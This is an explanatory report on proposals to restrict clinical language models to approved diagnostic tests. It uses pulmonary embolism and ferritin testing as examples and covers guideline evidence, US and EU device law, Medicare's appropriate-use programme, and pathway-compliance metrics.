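# Restricting language models to approved diagnostic tests: safety, accuracy and pathway compliance

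## What does it mean to restrict a model to approved tests?

Large language models, the software behind today's chatbots, can read a patient's history and suggest which diagnostic test to do next. One proposed safeguard would let a model recommend a test only if the test is approved for the condition that the clinician or the model suspects. For a possible blood clot in the lung, the model could propose the blood test and the scans that doctors accept for such clots, but not, say, a whole-body scan or a panel of genetic tests. Most of the difficulty with this rule lies in defining "approved" and "suspects".

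### The diagnostic loop

In diagnosis, a clinician suspects a condition, chooses a test, reads the result, revises the suspicion, and then either chooses another test or stops. The suspected condition is the disease that the clinician (or a model) is currently trying to confirm or rule out. It is usually part of a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the patient's findings, ideally with a probability for each. For sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the list might include a clot in the lung, pneumonia, a heart attack and a pulled muscle, and each test result makes some of these more likely and others less likely.

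Most evaluations of medical AI give the model a complete case and a set of answers to choose from. In the benchmark described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the model must instead request each finding and test from a second language model that has the case file. The benchmark records whether the final diagnosis is right and roughly what the tests would have cost. According to the paper, presenting the whole case at once can hide premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon), indiscriminate test ordering, and anchoring on an early guess. Restricting a model to approved tests is relevant to indiscriminate ordering, but it offers no obvious help with anchoring and could make it worse, since the early guess would also determine which tests remain available.

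A language model can do a small part of this work or nearly all of it. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents ACTMED, a system that leaves a good deal to the clinician. ACTMED starts from a differential diagnosis that someone else has drawn up and takes its diseases one at a time, as yes-or-no questions. The clinician supplies what is known about the patient, and the model estimates the probability of the disease. For each candidate test, the model then generates several plausible results and re-estimates the probability under each. The software picks the test with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose possible results would shift the estimate most on average. The clinician reviews the suggestion, carries out the test and enters the real result, and the cycle repeats until no remaining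 test looks likely to shift the estimate enough to matter.

ACTMED recommends tests, but other systems order them, so the model's choice becomes a request in the health record without a clinician in between. The agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated health records, can request diagnostic studies directly. MIRA, an agent that Jakob Kather's group describes in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), can do the same. For a patient with a cough, fever and breathlessness, MIRA fills in a request form (CT, chest, rule out pneumonia). The software files the form in the record's standard format and returns the stored report. If the original hospital never did that scan, MIRA receives only a notice that the result is unavailable.

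*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model only to assign probabilities to the available options. A separate program, the controller, then applies fixed rules. It carries out the most probable action, and it requests an individual blood test if the model gives ordering that test a probability of 0.5 or more.

All of these ordering systems ran on stored or simulated records, so a bad order harmed nobody. In a working hospital, a clinician can ignore a recommendation they disagree with, but when a model places orders itself, the approved list might be the only safeguard against a mistaken order.

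### The proposal

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue for the restriction in a single sentence of the ACTMED paper's discussion. They write that developers can improve safety by letting the model recommend "only tests that are clinically approved for the suspected conditions", and that this would keep the model aligned with established diagnostic pathways and regulatory guidelines.

The ACTMED paper suggests restricting a model to approved tests, but none of its experiments compares results with and without that restriction. ACTMED chose from short menus of tests, such as the ten blood values in the hepatitis C data, which included albumin and cholesterol. However, each menu was whatever the dataset contained. No medical body had approved it for the disease, and no comparison run gave the model a wider one. One comparison method imitates a guideline by using the same three tests for every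 patient, which is about as close as the paper comes to using an approved list, though still quite different from one.

An approved list is the set of tests permitted for one suspected condition, with any rules for their use. Several kinds of body could approve the tests, from drug and device regulators to specialist societies; the example below uses a guideline from specialist societies. A closed catalogue is much wider and holds every test a hospital offers, whatever the suspected condition. MIRA's menu of more than 85,000 options resembles a closed catalogue, but it includes treatments as well as tests, according to Nature Asia's press release on the work, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A closed catalogue prevents a model from requesting a test that does not exist, but not from requesting a real test that makes no sense for the patient.

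The proposal speaks of suspected conditions in the plural, and this changes how tight the restriction is. Write $A(d, K)$ for the tests approved for disease $d$ given what is known about the patient, $K$. If $D$ is the set of suspected diseases, the model may recommend any test in

$$P(D, K) = \bigcup_{d \in D} A(d, K),$$

that is, any test that appears on the list of at least one suspected disease. The longer the differential diagnosis, the more tests get through. With ten diseases under suspicion the model is hardly restricted at all, and with one it is restricted severely. The proposal leaves open how probable a disease has to be before it counts as suspected.

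### Suspected pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that has lodged in the arteries of the lung. It is dangerous and easy to miss, and its symptoms fit many other diseases. The current American guideline comes from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eight other societies (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*). It starts with the history and physical examination, which the clinician uses to estimate how likely a clot is before any test. Clinicians can use a score to help with this estimate. The Wells score, for example, gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, 3 if an embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis, 1.5 each for a heart rate above 100, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot, and 1 each for coughing blood and for cancer. A total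 below 2 means low probability and above 6 means high.

What the clinician may do next depends on that estimate.

| Test | When the guideline supports it in adults |
|---|---|
| No test at all | Estimated probability below 15%, and the patient meets all eight "rule-out" criteria (under 50, normal heart rate and oxygen, no recent surgery and so on) |
| D-dimer, a blood test for traces of clotting | Probability below 50%; a value under the threshold rules out an embolism without a scan |
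| CT pulmonary angiography, a CT scan of the lung arteries | Probability above 50%, or a raised D-dimer |
| Ventilation/perfusion scan, which compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs | The patient needs imaging but cannot have the CT scan |
| Ultrasound of the leg veins | Mainly after a confirmed embolism, if the legs show signs of a clot or the result would change treatment; no use for diagnosis after a negative CT scan |
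| Echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart | After a confirmed embolism, to assess strain on the heart; not to confirm or refute one |

Almost every row includes a condition that a list of test names would omit. If the software stored only "D-dimer, CT pulmonary angiography, ventilation/perfusion scan", a model could follow the list and still mistakenly send a low-risk patient straight to CT, or order a D-dimer for a high-risk patient and stop when it came back normal. *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician* (de Wit, 2026) condenses the guideline to eight points but still specifies that a D-dimer below the threshold excludes an embolism in patients at low or intermediate probability.

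Even the meaning of a result can depend on an earlier answer. Under one accepted method, the YEARS algorithm, the clinician asks whether the patient has signs of a leg clot, whether the patient is coughing blood, and whether an embolism is the most likely diagnosis. If all three answers are no, the D-dimer threshold is 1,000 μg/L. If any answer is yes, it is 500. A patient with a result of 800 therefore needs a scan only if at least one answer was yes. A clinical pathway is the full set of ordered steps for a condition, including which test follows which result. To prevent the mistakes above, an approved list has to contain a fair amount of the pathway.

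Guidelines also approve tests to different degrees. Creager and colleagues give their strongest class of recommendation to CT for high-probability patients. They put the age-adjusted D-dimer threshold one class lower, and a version of YEARS for pregnant patients lower still, saying its use "may be reasonable". Whoever turns the guideline into a list must decide which classes to include. A list limited to the strongest class would leave out the age-adjusted threshold, which can spare low-risk patients a scan.

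### Following the pathway and getting the diagnosis right

Work on this subject often uses two measures. Pathway compliance is how closely the choice and sequence of tests match the clinical pathway. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of patients whose final diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis, the one the evaluators treat as correct. The two measures may not rise and fall together.

An invented patient, a 62-year-old man, has sharp pain when he breathes in and a heart rate of 104. He takes no blood thinners, and his doctor thinks a strained muscle is more likely than a clot. His only points on the Wells score are 1.5 for his heart rate, so his probability of a clot is low. The age-adjusted threshold for D-dimer is ten times the patient's age, here 620 μg/L. His result is 580, so the pathway ends without a scan. A model that recommends exactly these steps complies fully with the pathway.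 If he does have a small clot, however, that model misses it, while a second model that skips the D-dimer and recommends CT at once reaches the right diagnosis but complies poorly. A restriction that only listed the names of approved tests would have allowed the second model's recommendation.

A clot would be rare in a patient like this man. Creager and colleagues cite a study of 3,346 patients in which doctors relied on the age-adjusted threshold. Among patients over 50 whose results fell, like his, between the standard threshold of 500 and the age-adjusted one, 0.3% had a clot within three months. The field accepts a failure rate of up to 2% because testing has harms of its own. Fewer than 10% of the people whom doctors evaluate for an embolism have one. The second model's habit of ordering scans gave the right result for this patient, but scanning everybody would expose the other 90% or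 more to radiation with no benefit.

Compliance is also harder to score than the example suggests. In the supplement to the MIRA paper, Kather and colleagues point out that several diagnostic routes can lead to the same correct diagnosis, and that the choice between ultrasound and CT may depend on what a hospital has available. Coarse measures can also miss departures from the pathway. One of the measures Bao and colleagues used was how often their agent obtained the test on which the guideline bases the diagnosis, which for pulmonary embolism is CT. Judged by that measure alone, the second model above would pass because it ordered the CT.

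### What the argument assumes

If a model can follow the pathway and still be wrong, keeping it to approved tests does not by itself make patients safer. Concluding that the restriction improves safety requires four premises, each followed below by the later question that examines it.

1. The suspicion is right, or at least the true disease is among those suspected (*What happens when the patient needs a test that is not on the list?*). Bao and colleagues report a patient with pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgeons had removed the gallbladder. From the history alone their model gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89 and pulmonary embolism 0.05. The embolism stood at 0.45 after an abdominal CT and at 0.96 after a chest CT, and it was the correct diagnosis. The guideline test for an inflamed gallbladder is ultrasound, so a strict list for the leading suspicion might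 have offered neither scan. Whether 0.05 counts as "suspected" could have decided the case.

2. The list is complete and current (*Who approves a test for a condition, and does the law require the restriction?*). The 2026 guideline appeared in February of that year and takes in selected studies up to April 2025, so it was ten months behind the research on the day it came out. Before that the gap was far longer: according to Endovascular Today's *The 2026 AHA/ACC Guideline for the Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, there had been no comprehensive update since the American Heart Association's statement of 2011. For some problems there is no pathway to copy. The clinicians and senior medical students who reviewed ACTMED's choices thought decision support most valuable in just those cases, which is awkward for a safeguard that needs a list.

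3. The listed tests are safer for this particular patient than the tests the model would otherwise have recommended (*Which ordering errors can the restriction prevent?*). Guidelines rest on studies of groups. Most studies of D-dimer strategies, for example, left out people already taking anticoagulants, so a normal result says less about them. The preamble to the embolism guideline describes its advice as meeting patients' needs in "most, but not all, circumstances" and warns against using it to replace clinical judgment.

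4. The software really does enforce the list (*How is the restriction enforced in software?*). A hard restriction is a rule in the software that makes a test outside the permitted set impossible to recommend. A soft restriction, such as an instruction in the model's prompt, only discourages it. The ACTMED authors write of "constraining" the model, which sounds like a hard restriction, but they do not say how they would build it. For pulmonary embolism the software would need more than the name of the test: it would have to know the patient's risk estimate and the D-dimer result at the moment the model asks for a scan.

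## Who approves a test for a condition, and does the law require the restriction?

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would limit the model to tests that are "clinically approved", a phrase with no settled meaning in medicine or law. At least five kinds of approval could satisfy it. Each concerns a different question, and the answers differ widely for one common blood test, which measures ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Doctors mostly order it when they suspect that a lack of iron is causing a patient's anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood.

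### Five kinds of approval for one blood test

A regulator decides whether a manufacturer may sell a test for a stated purpose, called its intended use. In its device rules, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes ferritin tests as an aid in diagnosing diseases such as iron deficiency anaemia and haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. A hospital can infer from the clearance that the product measures ferritin acceptably, but not which patients need the test or when. Doctors may also order a cleared test for other purposes. *A guide to aid the selection of diagnostic tests* (Kosack, Page and Klatser, 2017), which draws on the experience of Médecins Sans Frontières, makes regulatory approval one of six steps in choosing a test. The buyer defines the test's purpose, reviews the market, checks regulatory approval, assesses the test's accuracy under ideal conditions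 and then in ordinary practice, and monitors it in routine use.

Many useful tests have no clearance. American laboratories develop and run many of their own tests, especially genetic ones, and in 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated these as devices. A list limited to cleared products would exclude these tests.

Guideline committees do link tests to suspected conditions. *Comparison of diagnostic algorithms used in guidelines on nutritional anaemias in adults* (Roemer, den Elzen and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 guidelines from six countries. All 13 that covered iron deficiency included ferritin. Some used it alone, while others added red cell size, a marker of inflammation or several measures of iron transport. Ferritin would therefore be on any approved list for suspected iron deficiency, but the rest of the list would depend on the guideline.

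The American College of Radiology publishes ratings of how appropriate each type of scan is for a described clinical situation. Its panels score scans from 1 to 9, and the scores fall into three bands: usually appropriate, may be appropriate and usually not appropriate. As in the embolism guideline, whether a test is appropriate can depend on an earlier result. For a patient with a low or intermediate probability of pulmonary embolism, CT of the lung arteries is usually appropriate after a raised D-dimer and usually not appropriate after a normal one. The College rates only imaging, so ferritin and other blood tests have no rating, and software that treated a missing rating as a refusal would block them all.

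Insurers approve tests for payment. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, has a national coverage determination for "serum iron studies", with a long list of diagnosis codes that support a claim for ferritin. After a normal result, Medicare does not ordinarily consider a second ferritin test necessary unless the patient's condition changes. The listed codes are mostly for findings and confirmed diseases, because American coding rules tell outpatient clinicians to code the symptom or abnormal finding rather than a disease they only suspect. The proposed safeguard needs a list that links suspected diseases to tests, so a developer could not use the payment list as it stands.

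Hospitals and regional health services also write their own rules. One guideline in Roemer and colleagues' comparison, from the health board NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, defines anaemia in women as haemoglobin below 11.5 g/dL and iron deficiency as ferritin below 15 μg/L, or up to 50 μg/L in patients with chronic inflammation. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses thresholds of 12 g/dL and 30 μg/L. A hypothetical woman with no inflammation, a haemoglobin of 11.8 g/dL and a ferritin of 22 μg/L would have iron deficiency anaemia under the NICE thresholds, but neither anaemia nor iron deficiency under Glasgow's. If the software offered the ferritin test only to patients who met the definition of anaemia, the version using Glasgow's definition would not offer it to her.

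Of these five, only guidelines and appropriateness ratings specify when a test suits a patient who has not yet been diagnosed, and the ratings cover only scans. A list of approved tests for general diagnosis would therefore have to come mainly from guidelines, perhaps supplemented by local rules, and it could be no better than the guidelines' choice of tests.

### How strong is the evidence for guidelines' choices?

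Misra and Barth (2014) asked *How good is the evidence base for test selection in clinical guidelines?* They returned to the subject with five colleagues from European laboratory medicine in *How useful are laboratory practice guidelines?* (Misra, Moberg-Aakre and colleagues, 2015). The second paper described the evidence for diagnostic tests as largely observational, with few randomised trials of how a test affects patients' care. Its examples were two widely trusted tests. Only observational evidence supported using glycated haemoglobin to diagnose diabetes, or troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, to diagnose heart attacks.

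Those examples show that weak evidence for a test does not necessarily mean the test is bad. A test helps a patient only through the treatment that follows, so a trial has to follow people through both the test and the treatment, and few researchers run such trials. Where trials are missing, the committee relies on its judgment.

*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (2025) reviews cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and counts recommendations of every kind, including those on treatment. Only 14% had the highest level of evidence, level A, which generally means several randomised trials. Another 46% had level C, which is mostly expert opinion. These proportions changed little over the twelve years.

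The figures can be much lower for a single test. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance in the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology* (2023) counts 92 recommendations on MRI scans of the heart, of which two had level A evidence, 34 level B and 56 level C. Forty of the 92 were in the strongest class of recommendation, but only 36 had evidence better than level C, so at least four of the strongest recommendations rested on level C. A hospital that limited its approved list to the strongest class would still include some recommendations based on expert opinion.

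Guideline writers do not always report what evidence they used. *A systematic review for the evidence of recommendations and guidelines* (2024) found that, of 76 guidelines on scans that combine nuclear imaging of the heart with CT or MRI, a quarter reported no evidence and 7.9% relied on systematic reviews. The 13 iron deficiency guidelines did better. Roemer and colleagues judged that two rested on systematic reviews or meta-analyses, nine on individual studies and two on expert opinion. Yet these guidelines arrived at different cut-offs, even though they frequently cited one another. None named the manufacturer or the measurement method behind its ferritin threshold, although Misra and colleagues point out that the right threshold for a blood test can depend heavily on the method. Regulators clear a particular product, but guidelines recommend only "ferritin", so software that stores one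 universal cut-off does not account for differences between products.

Guideline committees sometimes recommend tests on weak evidence, as they have for childhood asthma. *The quality of paediatric asthma guidelines* (Thomas, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 recommendations on seven tests from 11 guidelines. The supporting evidence was mostly of very low quality, partly because asthma has no definitive test to check the others against. All 11 guidelines recommended spirometry, in which the child blows into a device that measures airflow, for children from about age five or six. They disagreed about peak flow, chest X-ray and blood antibody tests. NICE conditionally supported peak flow and the European Respiratory Society conditionally advised against it, though both cited the same primary study.

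Guidelines also gave different advice on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. They had much the same evidence on the accuracy of keyhole surgery as a diagnostic test, according to *Comparison of clinical practice guidelines methods to reach diagnostic test recommendations* (2024). Their advice probably differed because the committees weighed benefits and harms differently. The same review cites an earlier analysis of 15 recommendations on tests, only three of which considered how well the treatment after the test works.

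Clinicians seem to notice the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. *Diagnostic test guidelines based on high-quality evidence had greater rates of adherence* (2018) found that, in primary care, recommendations based on low-quality evidence had 38% more non-adherent testing than those based on high-quality evidence, and those based on very low-quality evidence had 24% more. This does not prove that clinicians were right to depart from the weaker recommendations. But a hard restriction would enforce strong and weak recommendations equally, so it would be most restrictive where clinicians now use the most discretion.

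### Differences between countries and the age of guidelines

A language model restricted to approved tests may need a different list in each country, because national guidelines can recommend the same test for different conditions. C-reactive protein (CRP), for example, is a blood marker of inflammation that a GP can measure from a finger prick in about four minutes. *Adoption of C-reactive protein point-of-care tests* (2023) describes the Dutch and English guidelines on its use. The Dutch College of General Practitioners recommends the test for adults with a cough, suspected diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or a flare-up of chronic lung disease, if the diagnosis is uncertain. In England, NICE recommends it only for adults with suspected pneumonia. Neither country has a guideline that recommends it for children in primary care.

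National lists can also include the same test but use different thresholds for an abnormal result. In children's spirometry, the main figure is the share of a full breath that the child can blow out in the first second. The Global Initiative for Asthma generally treats a result below 90% as obstructed airflow, the American guideline below 85% and the European one below 80%. A result of 83% therefore counts as obstructed under the first two but not under the European guideline. Since the result determines the next step in the clinical pathway, the software has to take the threshold and the list from the same guideline.

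Updates are slow and irregular. The 15-year wait for the 2026 embolism guideline was not exceptional. When Roemer and colleagues collected the latest version of each anaemia guideline in February 2024, the American Medical Directors Association's dated from 2007. The American asthma guideline also dates from 2007, and its 2020 revision covered only six priority topics. One international consensus on childhood asthma appeared in 2012 and had no update by the time Thomas and colleagues searched ten years later. A hospital that copied such documents into software would need somebody to own the list, date each entry and remove what had expired. (How outdated lists lead to missed diagnoses belongs to *What happens when the patient needs a test that is not on the list?*)

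### American law: when the software counts as a medical device

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues expect the restriction to keep a model in line with both pathways and "regulatory guidelines". In the United States, the main regulatory question is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the FDA's device requirements apply, which can include review before sale. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but developers plan around it.

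Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to a model restricted to a guideline's list of tests.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Role of a guideline list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs it may not use | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern such as an ECG trace | Irrelevant |
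| 2. Inputs it may use | Display, analyse or print medical information about the patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines | Helpful; guidelines are a named example, but textbooks and peer-reviewed studies also qualify |
| 3. Recommendations | Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment | Helpful if it leaves the clinician options; not required |
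| 4. Independent review | Let the professional examine the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software | Helpful, since the clinician can look the guideline up; neither required nor sufficient |

No criterion requires an approved list. The FDA gives examples of software outside the definition. One analyses a patient's symptoms and gives the clinician a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. The example does not mention a guideline. Another offers test and treatment orders for adults with symptoms of pneumonia "based on clinical guidelines", which is close to the proposed safeguard. Both would still have to meet criterion 4.

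Restricting software to a list of approved tests does not keep it from being a device if it fails on other grounds. A model that reads the ECG trace itself fails criterion 1, even if it then recommends only guideline tests, but one that reads a cardiologist's written report of the trace may pass. Software that advises patients directly is a device regardless of its sources. Agents that place orders, such as MIRA, would have difficulty meeting criterion 3 because they act in place of the clinician's judgment.

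The FDA also does not consider criterion 4 met when the decision is critical and time-sensitive, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that detects stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm. Suspected pulmonary embolism is not among the examples, but in an emergency department it would probably count as critical and time-sensitive. If so, a model that followed the 2026 embolism guideline exactly would still be a device.

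For Criterion 4, the FDA also recommends that developers identify the guideline with its date or version, explain in plain language how the software arrives at its recommendations, describe the data and validation studies, and point out missing patient information. A list of approved tests meets the first recommendation and helps with the second, but it does not explain why a language model chose one permitted test over another. ACTMED comes closer to explaining that choice than a chatbot alone, because the clinician can inspect its simulated results.

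### What changed for a single recommendation

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation generally failed criterion 3, which pushed developers to display several options even if only one made sense. The January 2026 version keeps that reading, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the software remains a device and the FDA could change its policy.

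The FDA issued the new version on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. The guidance's history describes the change as a minor correction that deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages, but urgency is still a factor under criterion 4.

In the policy's examples, software may give a single diagnosis where the alternatives are highly improbable, or assign a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, as long as a professional reviews the result. Software that assigns patients with acute back pain after an injury to one pathway remains a device. For radiology reports, the FDA accepts a specific diagnostic recommendation "based on clinical guidelines" but not one built on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. A guideline list is most useful legally for showing that a single recommendation has a respectable basis.

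However, the only test on the list may not be the only clinically appropriate test. If a hospital approves one scan for a condition and the software recommends it, but a second scan would also have been reasonable, the case falls outside the FDA's policy as worded. A very short list could therefore make a product's legal position worse.

The same point applies to ACTMED's single top choice. In one hepatitis C case, the first-round scores were 0.316 for the liver enzyme AST, 0.191 for bilirubin and 0.172 for ALT, another liver enzyme. All three are ordinary blood tests, and it would be hard to argue that only AST was appropriate. If the software showed the clinician the whole ranking, it would match the FDA's example of a prioritised list without being restricted to approved tests.

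### European law

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing individual patients is a device, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice took this view under the older rules in 2017, in a case about software that used patients' data to warn doctors of drug interactions and excessive doses. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can check.

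The regulation then classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body has to assess the product before sale. A recommender for suspected pulmonary embolism might well be classed above IIa, since a missed clot can kill. Some older software has until the end of 2028 to comply, but this extension doesn't cover new language-model products.

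The AI Act of 2024 adds further duties for AI that is itself a medical device and needs an independent assessment, which it classes as high-risk. Makers must manage risks, govern their training data, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and disregard or override its output. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed device reforms under which the high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. With either start date, the duties do not yet apply in December 2026, whereas the device regulation already does.

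Neither law requires a developer to restrict a model to approved tests. A developer could offer the restriction as one of its risk controls, but would then have to show that it reduces risk, taking into account the risk of withholding a test the patient needs. A separate regulation for laboratory diagnostics covers the tests themselves. Like FDA clearance, it governs products and their intended purposes. In both jurisdictions, the restriction may help a developer make its case to a regulator, but it does not guarantee compliance, and a model can comply without it. Liability and record-keeping are discussed in *How can the restriction be audited?*

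### Medicare's attempt to make doctors consult criteria

The United States once legislated for something close to the proposal, but for doctors instead of models. In the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014, Congress required clinicians who ordered CT, MRI or nuclear scans for Medicare outpatients to consult appropriate-use criteria first, through approved decision-support software. Suspected pulmonary embolism was one of eight priority areas. In this report's terms, this was a soft restriction with a compulsory consultation, because clinicians could still order a scan that the criteria rated poorly. The law provided for later requiring prior authorisation from clinicians who did so unusually often.

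The programme never reached the penalty stage. Congress had wanted the programme to begin in 2017. Medicare's administrators started a test period in January 2020, in which they paid claims whether or not the doctor had consulted the criteria, and then kept extending it. In November 2023 they announced that they would pause the programme and withdraw its regulations from 1 January 2024. Congress had not repealed the underlying law.

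The obstacle was the link to payment. The doctor who ordered the scan had to consult the criteria, but the radiology provider who performed it had to report the consultation on its claim or lose the payment. Medicare's computers could not reliably identify which claims were exempt from the rule. The administrators concluded that they could not check claims in real time, as the law required, without refusing legitimate ones and perhaps leaving patients with the bill.

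The programme stopped before anyone could measure its effect under penalties, so its failure is not evidence that appropriateness criteria are a bad way to choose scans. A hospital can avoid the handover between two providers that caused Medicare's programme to fail by using software that checks the order as the clinician or model makes it, inside the same record system. The software still has to recognise which patients and orders the rule covers, and it needs a way to handle patients it classifies wrongly.

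## Which ordering errors can the restriction prevent?

Medicare's programme applied only to scans that doctors ordered, so it could not catch a doctor's failure to order a scan that a patient needed. An approved list has the same limitation. It can prevent a model from ordering tests that are not on the list, but it cannot make the model order an approved test when a patient needs one. How much the restriction improves safety therefore depends on which mistakes models make.

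### Six kinds of ordering error

The right-hand column of this table assumes a hard restriction that stores only the names of approved tests.

| Error | Example | Does the list block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test does not exist | An invented test name or code | Yes |
| The test is real, but the patient has no reason to have it | A thyroid test for a suspected lung clot | Only if the test is on no suspected condition's list |
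| The test would harm this patient | A CT scan with contrast dye for someone severely allergic to the dye | Only if the test is off the list for everybody |
| A needed test is missing | No CT scan after a raised D-dimer | No |
| The tests are right but their order is wrong | A biopsy before the scan that shows whether a biopsy is safe | No |
| The model stops too early | A diagnosis after one blood sample, when the disease shows up as a change between samples | No |

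Invented tests are the easiest errors to block. A closed catalogue is enough to prevent them, but merely instructing the model to stay within a list is not. Zayed, Frans and Delvaux (2025), in *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the menu of 1,259 laboratory tests at Leuven's university hospitals in Belgium. The model did not keep to the menu, so they added another AI assistant to correct the test codes. Even then, 1.9% of the recommendations were for tests not on the menu, and 5.8% had a missing or wrong code.

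Unnecessary tests are harder to catch, because a test can be on the list and still be pointless for the patient. For example, a list of names would let a model order CT angiography after a normal D-dimer, or order the same scan repeatedly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built a benchmark from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital and tested ten models on 400 of them. If the hospital had never done a test, the benchmark returned a message that no result was available. Several models then kept reordering the test until they reached the 20-step limit. In runs of the medical model Hulu-Med that reached the limit, two thirds of the steps were repeat orders of this kind, most often for CT angiography.

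Whether a test is harmful can depend on when the patient has it. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hospital in which language models play the doctors. In one case, the model examines a lump on the top of a 72-year-old's head and advises against a biopsy until scans have ruled out a connection to the inside of the skull. Biopsy is an ordinary test for a skin lump and would probably be on an approved list, so a list that only names tests would have allowed a less careful model to order it first. A list with conditions could prevent this error by withholding the biopsy until the scan results were in, but it could not make the model request the scans.

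A list of permitted tests, however detailed, cannot prevent omissions, and the Boston benchmark contains many. When models missed heart attacks, they had typically looked at only one of three available troponin results, although a rise between samples often reveals the damage. Models also took a normal troponin to mean that nothing dangerous was wrong, and never ordered the CT angiography that would have shown a pulmonary embolism or a tear in the aorta. An approved list for those conditions would have permitted all the missing tests.

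### How to measure compliance

Three sets of tests are enough to define the simplest measures of pathway compliance: the tests the model ordered ($O$), the tests the list permits ($P$) and the tests the clinical pathway requires for this patient ($R$). With bars for the number of tests in a set,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|O \cap P|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|O \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|O \cap R|}{|O \cup R|}.$$

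Precision is the share of ordered tests that are on the approved list, and recall is the share of required tests that the model ordered. Overlap falls when the model orders extra tests or misses required ones. Studies without an approved list usually calculate precision against the tests experts chose for the case, which is a stricter standard.

Under a hard restriction, the model can order only tests on the list, so its precision is 100% if it orders any test. That figure can mean little, as one patient in the Boston benchmark shows. He is 55 and has had three weeks of chest pain that comes on when he walks and worsens when he breathes in. His heart rate is 124. In the hospital's records, his ECG is abnormal but inconclusive, his troponin is normal and his chest X-ray is clear. His D-dimer is 2,062 μg/L, about four times the upper limit of normal, and CT angiography shows clots in every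 lobe of his lungs.

Suppose a restricted model investigates the same man for a suspected heart attack or pulmonary embolism. It is permitted to order six tests: ECG, troponin, chest X-ray, D-dimer, CT angiography and echocardiogram. The pathway requires four of them: ECG, troponin, D-dimer and, because his D-dimer is raised, CT angiography. The model orders the ECG, troponin, D-dimer and chest X-ray, then attributes the pain to a strained muscle without ordering CT angiography.

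All four tests the model ordered are on the list, so its precision is 100%. It ordered three of the four required tests, so its recall is 75%. The ordered and required sets share three of five distinct tests, so the overlap is 60%. A model could get these fairly high scores and still send home a man with clots in both lungs.

Recall does not measure how serious an error is, because it counts an ECG and the decisive scan equally. Weighting errors by potential harm can correct this. The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts an error that could cause severe harm 24 times as much as one that could cause mild harm.

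Precision, recall and overlap all ignore the order of the tests. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, use a measure of the whole path, which they call the pathway consistency cost. A judge model compares every step of the guideline's pathway with every step the tested model took and rates how well each pair matches. The software converts the ratings into mismatches, from 0 for the same step to 1 for unrelated steps. It then lines up the two sequences so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, without changing the order of either. A step can pair with more than one step in the other sequence, because the sequences may differ in length. The cost is the average mismatch over the $K$ pairs in this alignment:

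$$\text{PCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{i_k,\,j_k},$$

where $D_{i_k,\,j_k}$ is the mismatch between step $i_k$ of the pathway and step $j_k$ of the model. A perfect match costs 0%.

A pathway might have three steps: estimating the probability of an embolism, measuring the D-dimer and doing a CT scan. If a model skips the D-dimer, one of the three pairs in the best alignment is a complete mismatch, so the alignment penalty is 33%. If it takes all three steps but does the scan before the D-dimer, the penalty is at least 50%, even though recall and overlap for the two tests are both 100%.

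### How models order tests without an approved list

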